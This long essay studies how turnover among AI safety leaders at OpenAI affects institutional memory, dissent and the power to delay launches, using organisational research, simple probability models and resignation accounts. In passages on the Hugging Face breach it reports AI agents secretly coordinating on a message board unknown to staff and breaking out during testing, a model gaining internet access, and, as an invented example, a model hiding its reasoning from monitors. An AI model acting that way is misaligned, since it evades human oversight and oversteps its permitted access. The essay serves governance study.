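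A t of 18 months is slightly longer than the time between OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and the start of its rewrite in August 2026. For that t, the chance is about 0.65 if T is 42.5 months, a figure from research on risk and compliance officers outside AI, and about 0.17 if T is 10 months. OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness up to July 2026 averaged only about seven and a half months in the post, which would give a chance of 0.09.

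A lab can protect itself by having several people know the same thing. If three people know it, and each leaves independently after a mean tenure of 10 months, the chance that all three have gone after 18 months is 0.835³, or about 0.58. So the chance that at least one remains is 0.42, two and a half times the chance if only one person knew it.

That gain depends on the three leaving independently. If they always leave together, three holders are no better than one, and the chance that at least one remains after 18 months is back to 0.17. In an intermediate case, half of each person's risk of leaving comes from events that remove all three at once, such as a reorganisation. The chance that no such event happens in 18 months is e^(−0.9), or 0.407. If none does, each person still has a 0.593 chance of leaving for personal reasons, so the chance that at least one stays is 1 − 0.593³, or 0.79.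 The overall chance that at least one remains is therefore 0.407 × 0.79, or 0.32.

| Who knows the reason for a decision | Mean tenure | Chance that at least one is in post after 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leader | 42.5 months | 0.65 |
| One leader | 10 months | 0.17 |
| Three leaders who leave independently | 10 months | 0.42 |
| Three leaders, half of whose risk is shared | 10 months | 0.32 |
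| Three leaders who always leave together | 10 months | 0.17 |

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke of Safety Systems, Sandhini Agarwal of the Safety Advisory Group and Scandinaro all left OpenAI or their posts there. Their reasons may have differed, but a new leader would have had fewer people to ask who had been present for decisions in 2025. OpenAI kept some continuity by choosing Heidecke's successor from within the company.

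The formula exaggerates the loss when a leader changes jobs within the company. When Quiñonero Candela gave up the Preparedness post, a spokesperson told the Obsolete newsletter that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". People often stay at a lab much longer than they stay in one post. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. If those departures were random, the authors stayed an average of two to three years after publication.

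Growth makes it harder to pass knowledge on. According to the same newsletter, OpenAI went from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, so more than half the staff had been there less than a year. Levitt and March write that having many newcomers is one condition in which organisations lose their experience, because the people who could teach the newcomers have limited time.

### Commitments whose sponsors left

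Easterby-Smith and Lyles say that a company may lose a routine because the people who championed it have left or lost their influence. Levitt and March give part of the reason, which is that making someone responsible for a policy also creates an advocate for it. If a lab then closes the team or leaves the post empty, the policy may stay in the files with nobody whose job is to insist on it.

A lab can let a promise lapse without forgetting it. Easterby-Smith and Lyles distinguish forgetting, which nobody necessarily plans, from unlearning, in which an organisation deliberately discards knowledge it no longer wants. A lab may also remember a promise and never keep it.

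The computing power that OpenAI promised to its Superalignment team seems to be a case of the last kind. If *Fortune* was right that the team never received the promised 20%, OpenAI was already failing to keep the promise while Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were still there, so their departure can't have caused the original shortfall. It may have ended any chance of making it up, since OpenAI then closed the team that could have claimed the computing power. The company later devoted a lot of computing power to a different kind of safety work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%, but that computing power is used to monitor models in use, not to research how to control much more capable ones.

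OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, about nine months after Mądry had left the post and three weeks after Quiñonero Candela had. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said he was happy overall with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Obsolete, he was referring to an earlier promise to test versions of a model that staff had fine-tuned (trained further) to perform better in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. Such tests matter because tests of an ordinary version may not show how much help the model could give after someone has adapted it.

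The timing fits the idea that commitments lapse when their sponsors leave, but nothing shows that the departures caused the change, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that Quiñonero Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new version. A head of preparedness who helped write the new version probably knew what the old one had promised, so this looks more like deliberate unlearning than forgetting.

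The safety drills are even weaker evidence. In the first framework, OpenAI assigned the Preparedness team to manage them. The April 2025 version seems to omit them, and by then the company had spread preparedness work across several teams. Only the order of these changes is known, and staff could have kept holding drills without a written promise or stopped before the revision.

When OpenAI does explain a change, a new safety leader can evaluate the reason. The company also removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's categories in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harms. Zvi quotes this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing, but anyone can check it. Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed manipulating people among the dangers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Whoever had to develop tests for it would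 have had good reason to look up the abandoned persuasion work and find out what had been wrong with it. Stelling and colleagues found that several labs' frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification, and noted that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A new safety leader with no access to the earlier discussions would have the same difficulty.

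The best evidence that written rules can survive turnover comes from the same framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set two levels of capability, High and Critical, and required safeguards during development for any model that reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed a model at that level for the first time, because with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then the leaders of Preparedness, Safety Systems and the Safety Advisory Group had all changed, but their successors still had the threshold and used it.

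People need to know more about a rule's history to rewrite it than to apply it. Constantin reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was revising the framework. David Robinson, who had led the drafting of the 2025 version, resigned by early October. The people revising it could read where the old thresholds were set, but they had fewer colleagues to ask why the drafters had rejected the alternatives.

### When forgetting helps

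Old knowledge can also make a lab slower to adapt. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which an organisation gets so practised at an inferior method that it never gains enough experience with a better one. A leader who spent two years perfecting tests for chatbots may keep refining them after the main danger has shifted to agents that work alone for days. Levitt and March also cite evidence that new leaders judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did, which could help if those predecessors were too easily satisfied.

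*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a simulation to show how turnover can help. An imaginary organisation has 50 members and faces a reality of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. On each fact, a member can believe 1, believe −1 or have no opinion. The organisation also has a set of official beliefs, called the code, which starts blank. In each period, members adopt the code's beliefs with a certain probability, called the socialisation rate, and the code moves towards the majority view among members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code.

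If nobody ever leaves, the members' beliefs and the code converge until they match, and learning stops even if some of the shared beliefs are false. Fast socialisation makes this worse, because the code changes only in response to members who disagree with it.

March then gave each member a fixed chance of leaving in every period and replaced the leavers with newcomers who had random beliefs. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods when socialisation was fast, but turnover made it less accurate when socialisation was slow. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. They helped because they brought different beliefs, some of which were improvements.

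The case for turnover is stronger when reality changes. In another run, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every period. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to chance, because everyone had come to agree and no one was bringing in new beliefs. When each person had a 10% chance of leaving per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. A later extension of the model, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that low levels of turnover were beneficial.

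Frontier labs resemble this changing world, since they release new models every few months and a test that was hard last year may now be useless. The 2025 framework is some evidence that new leaders can improve on old work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged it clearly better than the version published under Mądry, though underspecified. It found more coherent thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and more attention to models that misbehave when used inside the company. OpenAI (2025) had said two months earlier that the update would incorporate the past year's lessons, so at least some knowledge probably survived the change of leadership.

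Organisations may also forget less than people fear. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found much lower rates of forgetting in American wartime shipyards than earlier studies had. Keeping the same people does not prevent all forgetting either. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) found sizeable decay in the skills of ambulance crews.

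March's result depends on assumptions that fit some kinds of safety knowledge much better than others. In his model, knowledge that has entered the code stays there when its source leaves, so turnover never destroys a file or makes one unintelligible. The code also learns from the members closest to the truth, but a lab deciding whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe often can't tell which of its staff those are. With a 10% chance of leaving, about 45 of the 50 members stay from one period to the next, whereas a lab that replaces its only head of preparedness has replaced everyone in that post. Even in March's model, turnover lowered the average knowledge of individual members. That matters more in a small risk function, where one person may have to explain to an executive why a launch should wait.

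So the argument works well for technical knowledge, such as how to run a particular test or which attacks a filter should catch. It also works for beliefs about which dangers deserve most attention, because a newcomer may see dangers that a settled team has stopped noticing. March warned that the benefit shrinks if an organisation hires people who already share its beliefs. By that reasoning, Scandinaro, who came from another lab, was a more promising source of new ideas than an internal successor.

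The argument hardly applies to promises, because a commitment to an outside evaluator does not expire when the lab trains a new model. It does not apply to near misses either. Levitt and March point out that organisations learn badly from rare and serious events because they have so few of them, and a lab that has had three near misses and forgets one has lost a third of its evidence. The argument applies partly to thresholds, since the number may be out of date within a year but the reasoning behind it can still help whoever chooses the next one.

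### One-year terms on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI gave the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group one-year terms to try to get both continuity and new ideas. In the group's original design, the chief executive also appointed the ordinary members for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

A fixed term has a clear advantage over the random departures in the calculation because everyone knows when the leader will step down. The successor can sit in on decisions beforehand, and the outgoing leader can stay on as a member. A new leader also has less reason to defend last year's judgements. But Easterby-Smith and Lyles recommend regular rotation to companies that want to forget more, because people's memories are tied to the setting in which events happened. On their account, rotation weakens continuity unless something else preserves it.

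Overlapping membership could preserve the group's memory of its decisions. Suppose the group had twelve members on one-year terms, with one term ending each month. Six months after a decision, half of those who took part would still be members, and every newcomer would have served alongside people who were there. After a year, none would remain unless the chief executive had reappointed them. If all twelve terms ended on the same day, nobody who took part in a decision in the last month would still be a member a month later. Outsiders can't tell which pattern the real group resembles without knowing the members' names.

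One year is also short for this kind of work. Agarwal had led the group for two months when OpenAI published the Critical threshold in April 2025, and had left the company before it applied that threshold to Astra in September 2026. Whoever led the review of Astra could read the definition, but could learn the arguments behind it only from good notes or a colleague who had been there.

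## Why safety leaders leave or stay, and what each choice does to dissent

A new safety leader can learn from good notes why a threshold exists, but someone still has to insist on it when a launch is due. A leader who thinks the company is getting this wrong can keep arguing or leave. Much of the research on that choice starts from Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

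Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways still gave bad service when lorries were taking their freight, even over long distances. The railway could fall back on public money, so its managers hardly felt the loss of customers that economists would normally expect to make them improve. The shippers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would have complained most if they had had no alternative.

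Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and complaining "voice". He argued that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first when they have somewhere better to go. When a state school gets worse, for example, the parents who mind most may move their children to private schools, and those parents would also have been the most likely to demand changes. Easy exit can therefore weaken voice.

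A lab's managers may feel the loss of a safety leader as little as the railway's managers felt the loss of a shipper. The lab loses revenue when a customer leaves, but a departing safety leader is someone whose advice sometimes delayed revenue. The lab may also lose reputation and recruits, but those losses come later and are harder to measure.

Managers listen more carefully to someone who might really leave, so Hirschman did not conclude that organisations should lock people in. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sam Altman was chief executive again within days. The safety staff could not have made a comparable threat on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI worked on AGI safety, or roughly 4% of that workforce.

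Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models this part of the theory as a game. Members can leave, though they lose something by doing so, and leaders can prevent this by changing policy. Voice also has a downside for members, but it gives them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. So a safety leader who threatens to leave can't win concessions that would hurt the lab more than the departure would. If management thinks a resignation would do as much damage as a two-week launch delay, it might postpone the launch by a week to keep the leader, but not by a month.

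Hirschman argued that loyalty delays people's exit and so gives their objections more time to work. This is less certain for employees than for customers, because a loyal employee may keep quiet if a manager might treat an objection as disloyal. *Quitting before leaving* tested the idea on 499 managers in the restaurant industry. Those who intended to leave spoke up less, while emotional attachment to the company did not separately predict who spoke up. If safety leaders behave the same way, they may stop raising objections months before they resign.

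### Leaving the company but not the danger

Hirschman saw that exit is much less complete when an organisation produces a public good or harm that reaches members and non-members alike. A diner who leaves a bad restaurant for good no longer has to eat the food, but parents who choose a private school still live among people the state school educated. Similarly, an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it.

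Safety staff who work on catastrophic risks are in the same position. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, a former head of preparedness can catch the disease like anyone else. Leaders who resign lose their influence but remain just as exposed to the risk. A leader who cared only about reducing the danger would therefore stay as long as they could do more to reduce it inside the lab than elsewhere.

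Hirschman thought this reasoning could keep people from ever leaving, because the worse an organisation becomes, the more its members may feel they have to stay to prevent something worse. But when powerful states follow dangerous policies, he wrote, it helps to have "a measure of spinelessness" among the more enlightened officials, because some of them will still be in government when the crisis comes.

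But colleagues may stop taking the objections of those who stay seriously. Hirschman drew on former US official James Thomson's account of how Lyndon Johnson's administration treated people who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them speak, which eased everyone's conscience, but discounted their objections as predictable. Johnson reportedly greeted one aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A safety leader who asks for a delay before every launch could easily be treated the same way.

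The theory also leaves out people who resign mainly because they don't want to take part. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, Tech Brew reported. The resignation did not remove the adverts, but it meant Hitzig no longer worked for the company showing them. A safety leader can likewise resign to avoid helping to create a danger, even if they will still face it.

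### Do repeated exits weaken dissent?

Departures of safety leaders weaken dissent only if some of those who leave would have objected, their successors object less effectively, and neither the people who stay nor those who left, speaking from outside, make up the difference.

Some of the people who left OpenAI, such as Jan Leike, were clearly dissenters. But Dave Willner and Lilian Weng gave personal reasons for leaving, so a count of departures probably overstates how much dissent OpenAI lost.

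The strongest critics may not be the first to leave. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a formal model of US civil servants under presidents who make policy centrally. Officials who care about policy lose motivation when the president imposes decisions they dislike, and some quit to avoid being implicated. In the model, moderates are the most likely to quit. Officials with more extreme views may stay in the hope of shaping policy under the next president, and "slackers", who perform poorly, stay too. If extreme presidents from opposing sides alternate, the agency gradually loses the moderates who care about policy.

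Labs do not change their chief executives on a fixed schedule, so a determined critic has less reason to wait for the next one. Without a reason to wait, the model's prediction about who leaves is closer to Hirschman's. The part about slackers applies to labs more easily, because staff who don't much mind what the lab does have no reason to resign over it and would not argue much if they stayed.

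A lab may replace an objector with someone equally good. Nothing suggests that Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic to head preparedness at OpenAI, knew less about the dangers than his predecessors did. But nobody succeeded the leaders of the three teams that OpenAI closed.

Executives may at first listen less to a new safety leader than to an equally good predecessor. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* compared how much 7,578 employees of a restaurant chain thought they spoke up with how much their 335 general managers thought they did. Employees did well when both they and their manager thought they spoke up a lot, but fared worse when they thought they spoke up more than their manager had noticed. A new safety leader might object as often as the last one and still make less impression, because executives have not yet learnt when to take the objections seriously.

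The people who stay may also gain influence. When Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain both moved into more senior safety posts. In the US government, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis estimated that political factors raised turnover among senior civil servants by 30.9% in some agencies during an administration's first three years. But they also found suggestive evidence that vacancies at the top led lower-ranking executives to stay longer in the hope of promotion. That hope could discourage dissent, though, since someone waiting for promotion has a reason not to annoy the people who decide on it.

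A departure also changes whom junior staff can talk to. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) interviewed managers and professionals in several industries, then tested their theory in a second study. Work units did better when staff took their concerns to a leader with the power to act, and worse when the concerns circulated among colleagues. If a safety post is vacant, a tester with a worrying result may have only colleagues to tell.

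Whether people who raise objections stay or leave seems to depend on the managers who hear them. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) collected data from 136 restaurants at two points in time, including how open the management team was to change, how far managers took part in decisions and what resources they could draw on. Restaurants whose staff spoke up more lost fewer people if managers scored well on these measures, and more people if managers scored badly. *Voice more and stay longer* similarly links ethical leadership to more speaking up and a weaker intention to quit.

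These are correlations, mostly from restaurants, where staff might suggest a better rota, while a safety leader may be asking the company to give up weeks of revenue and its lead over a rival. The McClean result still offers a plausible reason why encouraging staff to speak up could backfire at a lab. People who raise concerns with someone who can't or won't act on them learn that doing so is pointless, and the best of them can find another job within days.

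### An invented cascade

One safety leader's exit could lead to others. At an imaginary lab, five safety leaders each stay only while they think management is likely enough to act on their objections. Their minimum acceptable chances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The actual chance starts at 0.45 and falls by 0.1 with each exit, because the remaining leaders have lost an ally.

| Leaders already gone | Chance of being heard | Lowest chance the next leader accepts | What the next leader does |
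| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Leaves |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 | Leaves |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Leaves |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | Leaves |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Leaves |

All five leave, although four of them were content at the start. Those four left only because others had.

If the lab instead finds good replacements and each exit lowers the chance by only 0.05, the chance after the first exit is 0.40. That is just enough for the leader who needs 0.4, so nobody else leaves. Slightly larger drops lead to more exits. The lab loses two leaders if each exit lowers the chance by 0.06, three if the drop is 0.08, and all five if it is more than 0.0875.

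Management could also have prevented the cascade from starting by making one concession that raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.5. Nobody leaves if the leaders fear a catastrophe enough to lower all their minimums by 0.1, as Hirschman's reasoning about public harms suggests they might. If good offers from rival labs instead raise every minimum by 0.1, three of the five leave even when good replacements limit each fall to 0.05.

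The example assumes that an exit always makes management less likely to listen. If a leader's public resignation embarrasses the company into taking those who stay more seriously, the chance that management listens might fall less or even rise. A run of departures also doesn't prove a cascade. Several people may leave because of the same event without influencing one another, and OpenAI's 2023 board crisis could have been such an event. Kokotajlo's remark that people had been giving up individually fits both explanations, since a cascade doesn't require anyone to coordinate.

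### Objecting from outside

A protest resignation combines exit with voice, because the leaver makes their reasons public to change the organisation or warn others. Hirschman expected such resignations where an organisation produces public harms, because the leaver still has a reason to fight its policies. They seem to have been rare in American government. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined 389 resignations by senior US officials between 1900 and 1970 and found that only 34, or 8.7%, involved a public protest. Officials who protested damaged their chances of returning to high office.

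Weisband and Franck contrasted the United States with Britain, where ministers resigned in protest more readily. A British minister who resigns normally keeps a seat in Parliament, and with it an audience and some allies. An American cabinet secretary who resigns usually has no political position left.

Safety leaders are closer to the British ministers in that they can find good jobs after a public quarrel. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI. But some people who leave stay silent. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, gave no reason when he resigned in February 2024, and when asked why he had quit, he said "no comment", according to *OpenAI exodus*. At that time, agreements with OpenAI restricted what some former staff could say.

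People who leave can also influence policy without a public dispute. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses LinkedIn data to follow US federal employees who left during presidential transitions. Those motivated by policy went disproportionately to non-profits, where they continued to influence policy. Miles Brundage similarly left OpenAI to work on AI policy independently.

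Dario Amodei is probably the most influential person to have left OpenAI over its direction. He co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and in autumn 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman backed the plan, according to Constantin. Amodei probably could not have won that support as a vice-president at OpenAI, but few people who leave will ever run a company that Altman has to take seriously. Founding Anthropic also gave OpenAI another rival, so his exit may have created some of the competitive pressure he now wants to reduce.

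Departures can also embolden the people who stay. Hirschman had argued that emigration relieved pressure on governments by removing their critics. He revised this view in 1993 after studying East Germany, where the mass departures of 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest. So many people left, and so publicly, that everyone could see how many others were unhappy. Scattered departures from a lab, most of them with polite farewells, are less likely to have that effect.

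Someone who has left a lab can still publish arguments and warn the public about its general direction. But they no longer see the lab's latest test results and can't raise a concern before a launch, so the lab still needs someone inside to object to a particular release.

### What four leavers wrote

Leike's account fits Hirschman's theory best, because he tried voice for a long time and left when he thought it had failed. Goldman and Kahn report that he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that they had reached "a breaking point". Lawfare quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and struggling for computing power.

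Leike seemed to think that voice could still work for others at OpenAI. He told employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them, though he may have meant this mainly as encouragement. But he had been one of the company's most senior objectors, and by Hirschman's reasoning, his departure made it harder for the remaining employees to bring about that change.

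Brundage's case fits less well. He left partly to publish more freely and be more independent, although OpenAI had not silenced him inside the company. He evidently saw that his departure would leave a gap. In his farewell message, he mentioned that some colleagues had valued his willingness to raise concerns, and he urged others to speak up because OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink.

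The best direct evidence for a cascade comes from Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research and left soon after him. Campbell's farewell message cited Brundage's departure and the closure of the AGI Readiness team as reasons for thinking that outside work would now be more effective. Campbell had also been unsettled by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". As in the invented example, earlier exits had lowered the value of staying. But Brundage's departure alone might not have been enough to make Campbell leave, because OpenAI had also closed the team and Campbell could no longer see a place there for that kind of work.

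David Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to push for "fundamental shifts" in OpenAI's staffing and culture, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that he and his colleagues had been so busy that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. He may never have had time to develop proposals for anyone to reject, a problem that Hirschman's theory largely misses.

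Robinson's doubt deserves to be taken seriously. He had led the drafting of the framework, and he left while OpenAI was rewriting it, when an experienced objector is unusually valuable. By his own account, his three and a half years there made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving people, so few colleagues could have matched his knowledge of earlier decisions.

There is also a good case for his choice to leave. He had concluded that much of the pressure for safety had to come from outside the company, and his essay in *The Atlantic* could reach legislators and regulators, unlike an internal memo. OpenAI responded publicly, though its spokesperson mostly listed improvements the company was already making. It is too early to say whether he achieved more by leaving than he would have by staying for the rewrite.

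All four wrote after they had decided to leave, when it is natural to make a decision sound more considered than it was. Leike's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week and expressed confidence in OpenAI. If Leike had resigned quietly, outsiders might well have interpreted the end of Superalignment very differently.

### People who stayed

No one has published a set of accounts from safety leaders who stayed that is comparable to the resignation letters of those who left. A safety leader who persuades management to add two weeks of testing usually can't talk about it, and the public sees only a slightly later launch. Resignation letters describe the times internal dissent failed, so anyone who relies on them will think it fails more often than it does.

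Some of the work that safety staff did from inside OpenAI is visible. By OpenAI's account, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela helped prepare the 2025 framework, and Joshua Achiam stayed for almost two years after Brundage left. The pause in internal access to OpenAI's model for long tasks also depended on safety staff who were still there to notice the model's failures.

People who stay can overestimate their influence, as Johnson's doubters probably did. They also have reasons to stay that are unrelated to safety, such as pay, interesting work and friends. But people who leave have mixed motives too, and someone who stays for the salary may still stop a dangerous launch.

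People who stay and argue from inside can also lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026, though the company denies that it was punishing them for speaking out. Whatever the cause, a dismissal can lower the remaining staff's hopes of being heard at least as much as a resignation does, and it gives them a reason to fear speaking up.

Constantin reports that in the same week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model after that version failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson was right that the company was sprinting, but it stopped that time, and it needed people who had stayed to run the tests and report the result. Outsiders can't tell whether those people had to argue hard for the decision or whether the failed tests settled it without any argument.

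## Whether a safety leader can still say no after a reorganisation

Saachi Jain gave OpenAI's public explanation for shelving the new version of Astra in September 2026. Jain had been head of safety systems for less than three months, at first on an interim basis, and reported to Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for research as well as safety. The launch did not go ahead, even though Jain's position looks like a weak one from which to stop it. Jain may have had more standing than the organisation chart suggests, or someone more powerful may also have wanted to stop the launch.

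### What standing consists of

A safety leader's standing is their practical power to be heard and obeyed. It is hard to observe directly, but people inside a lab, and sometimes outsiders, can check several things it depends on.

Whether a safety leader can still say no after a reorganisation depends partly on whom they report to. If the leader's manager is also responsible for how quickly the lab releases new models, an objection makes the manager's job harder, and that manager usually has a say in the leader's budget and promotion. Separate access to the top of the organisation, such as regular meetings with the board, can partly make up for this.

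It also matters whether the leader's recommendation is binding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards and can recommend deployment, according to AiNews, but executives can reject its recommendation. A rule that applies by default has more force. OpenAI says it added a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use while it was developing GPT-6 Astra, which presumably means that staff can't use a model until it passes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another default rule. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

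Defaults like these help a leader with few allies, because the people who want to carry on have to justify it. But someone still chooses the test's pass mark and decides which boundaries count as critical, and a leader with little standing may lose the argument over those choices before anyone runs the test. OpenAI applies the risk processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to released models, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A leader who wants to stop an internal training run for some other reason may find nothing in that document to cite.

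A safety leader's ability to say no also depends on who can overrule them, and whether that person has to leave a record. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay launches since 2024, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. That authority helps a safety leader only if the committee learns of the disagreement. An executive who has to send the committee written reasons for going ahead will think harder than one who can settle the matter in a meeting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes labs' policies as setting conditions for halting development and deployment, but says the labs expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

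A leader also needs staff and computing power to run tests, because an objection without results is easy to dismiss. OpenAI's monitoring gets more computing power as the amount of model activity it covers grows, so the head of safety does not have to bargain for it each time, as the Superalignment team apparently had to for its promised share. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments first. That is a good sign, though it is unclear whether safety leaders or research managers decided the order.

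Finally, time in post gives executives a record to judge by, though someone promoted from within may bring part of that record along.

The table shows how three kinds of leader would probably score. A particular lab could differ on any row.

| Part of standing | New permanent leader | Interim leader | Leader reassigned to a narrower safety job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting line | Can bargain over it before accepting | Usually has to take it as it is | May have an extra manager between them and the top |
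| Force of a recommendation | Full, on paper | Full on paper, but executives may prefer to wait for the successor | Full on one subject, weak on the others |
| Being overruled | Awkward for executives, who have just made the appointment | Easier, because the post will soon change hands | The board may never hear of it |
| Staff and computing power | Can ask for more as a condition of taking the job | Keeps what exists but struggles to get long commitments | Loses whatever belonged to the other subjects |
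| Time in post | None | None | Keeps a personal record, but only part of it may count |

An interim leader scores worst overall, mainly because everyone expects the arrangement to end. But an interim leader who does not want the permanent job has less to lose by objecting, and one with years at the company may know whom to persuade. Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before, so Jain probably had a stronger position than the word "interim" suggests. Dylan Scandinaro, who went from heading all preparedness work to concentrating on self-improving AI, fits the last column better. He may have more time to study that danger properly, but he no longer holds the post that let him compare it with the others.

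### Separate or embedded

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese and divided preparedness work by subject. Both changes move safety staff closer to the people who build the models, which raises the old question of whether a safety team works better inside the research organisation or apart from it.

Mark Chen wanted to make coordination easier and give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web. His argument holds only if safety staff in a separate team hear about problems too late to fix them easily, and if a leader in charge of both research and safety will protect safety when the two conflict.

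The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for the first assumption. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. At the time, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. The agents broke out during internal testing, so a safety team that waited to review a finished model would have been too late.

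A safety team can have early access to training runs without reporting to the head of research. OpenAI could have given a separate safety team the right to inspect any run, and that team would have had the same chance of noticing the message board. So the break-in strongly supports earlier inspection, but it is a much weaker argument for merging the reporting lines. Chen's point about coordination is a better argument for the merger. If safety and research have separate chiefs, every dispute about schedules or computing power may have to go up to Sam Altman, and a company that releases models every few weeks can't work that way for long. The drawback of merging them is that the chief executive may not hear about some disputes that he should.

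Critics of the new reporting line argue, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. On this view, safety staff report to the people they may need to challenge. This would do damage only if Glaese favoured progress over caution when it mattered and Jain had no other way to reach top leadership, and neither is certain. Glaese had been head of alignment and so had experience of safety work. But anyone in Glaese's job has to answer for both research and safety, and the next holder may come from a different background.

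The critics also objected to the division of preparedness work. Constantin wrote that no single team now held "the whole picture". OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, as quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had assigned one team both to run evaluations and to synthesise the reports. Synthesis matters if dangers combine. Suppose a cybersecurity lead finds that a model can break into well-protected systems but considers this acceptable because monitors read the model's reasoning. Another team finds that the model sometimes hides its reasoning but considers this acceptable because it thinks the model can't do much harm. Each judgement is sensible by itself, but the launch is dangerous because the model could break into those systems without the monitors noticing.

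"Nobody" is too strong, because all three subject leads report to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on every subject. But OpenAI seems to have lost a person whose main job was to put the findings together. Jain also has to run the rest of safety systems, and a committee that reads finished reports may not notice that two of them rely on contradictory assumptions.

Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a separate safety team finds 60% of serious problems in time to act and gets its way on 80% of those, so it prevents 48% of all serious problems. An embedded team that finds 80% but gets its way on only 60% of those also prevents 48%. The embedded team would prevent 56% if it kept most of its leverage and got its way 70% of the time, but only 40% if it got its way half the time. A team with early access and a separate reporting line might find 80%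 and get its way on 80% of those, which would prevent 64%, though slower coordination would probably take away some of that advantage.

The best evidence would therefore be a record of individual objections, showing when safety staff first raised each one and what happened next. If staff have raised problems earlier since July than they did before, and managers still act on them as often, Chen is right. If staff find more problems but managers postpone the fixes until after launch, the critics are right. A failure that spanned two subjects after each lead had separately approved the model would count heavily against dividing preparedness by subject. It would count in favour of the division if Jain or the advisory group caught such a combination before launch.

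A low number of blocked launches would be weak evidence of whether a safety leader can still say no. The number could be low because an embedded team persuades researchers to fix models during training, or because the safety team has given up objecting.

### Who stopped what in August and September

No such history is public, but OpenAI did stop or delay several pieces of work after the reorganisation began.

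| Decision | When | Grounds OpenAI gave | Who explained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the Hugging Face break-in; OpenAI announced it on 18 August | To secure research systems and widen monitoring | The company, and Altman on X |
| Longer hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To set higher safety and security requirements first | The company |
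| Pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October, by OpenAI's dating | A research model had gained limited internet access | The company |
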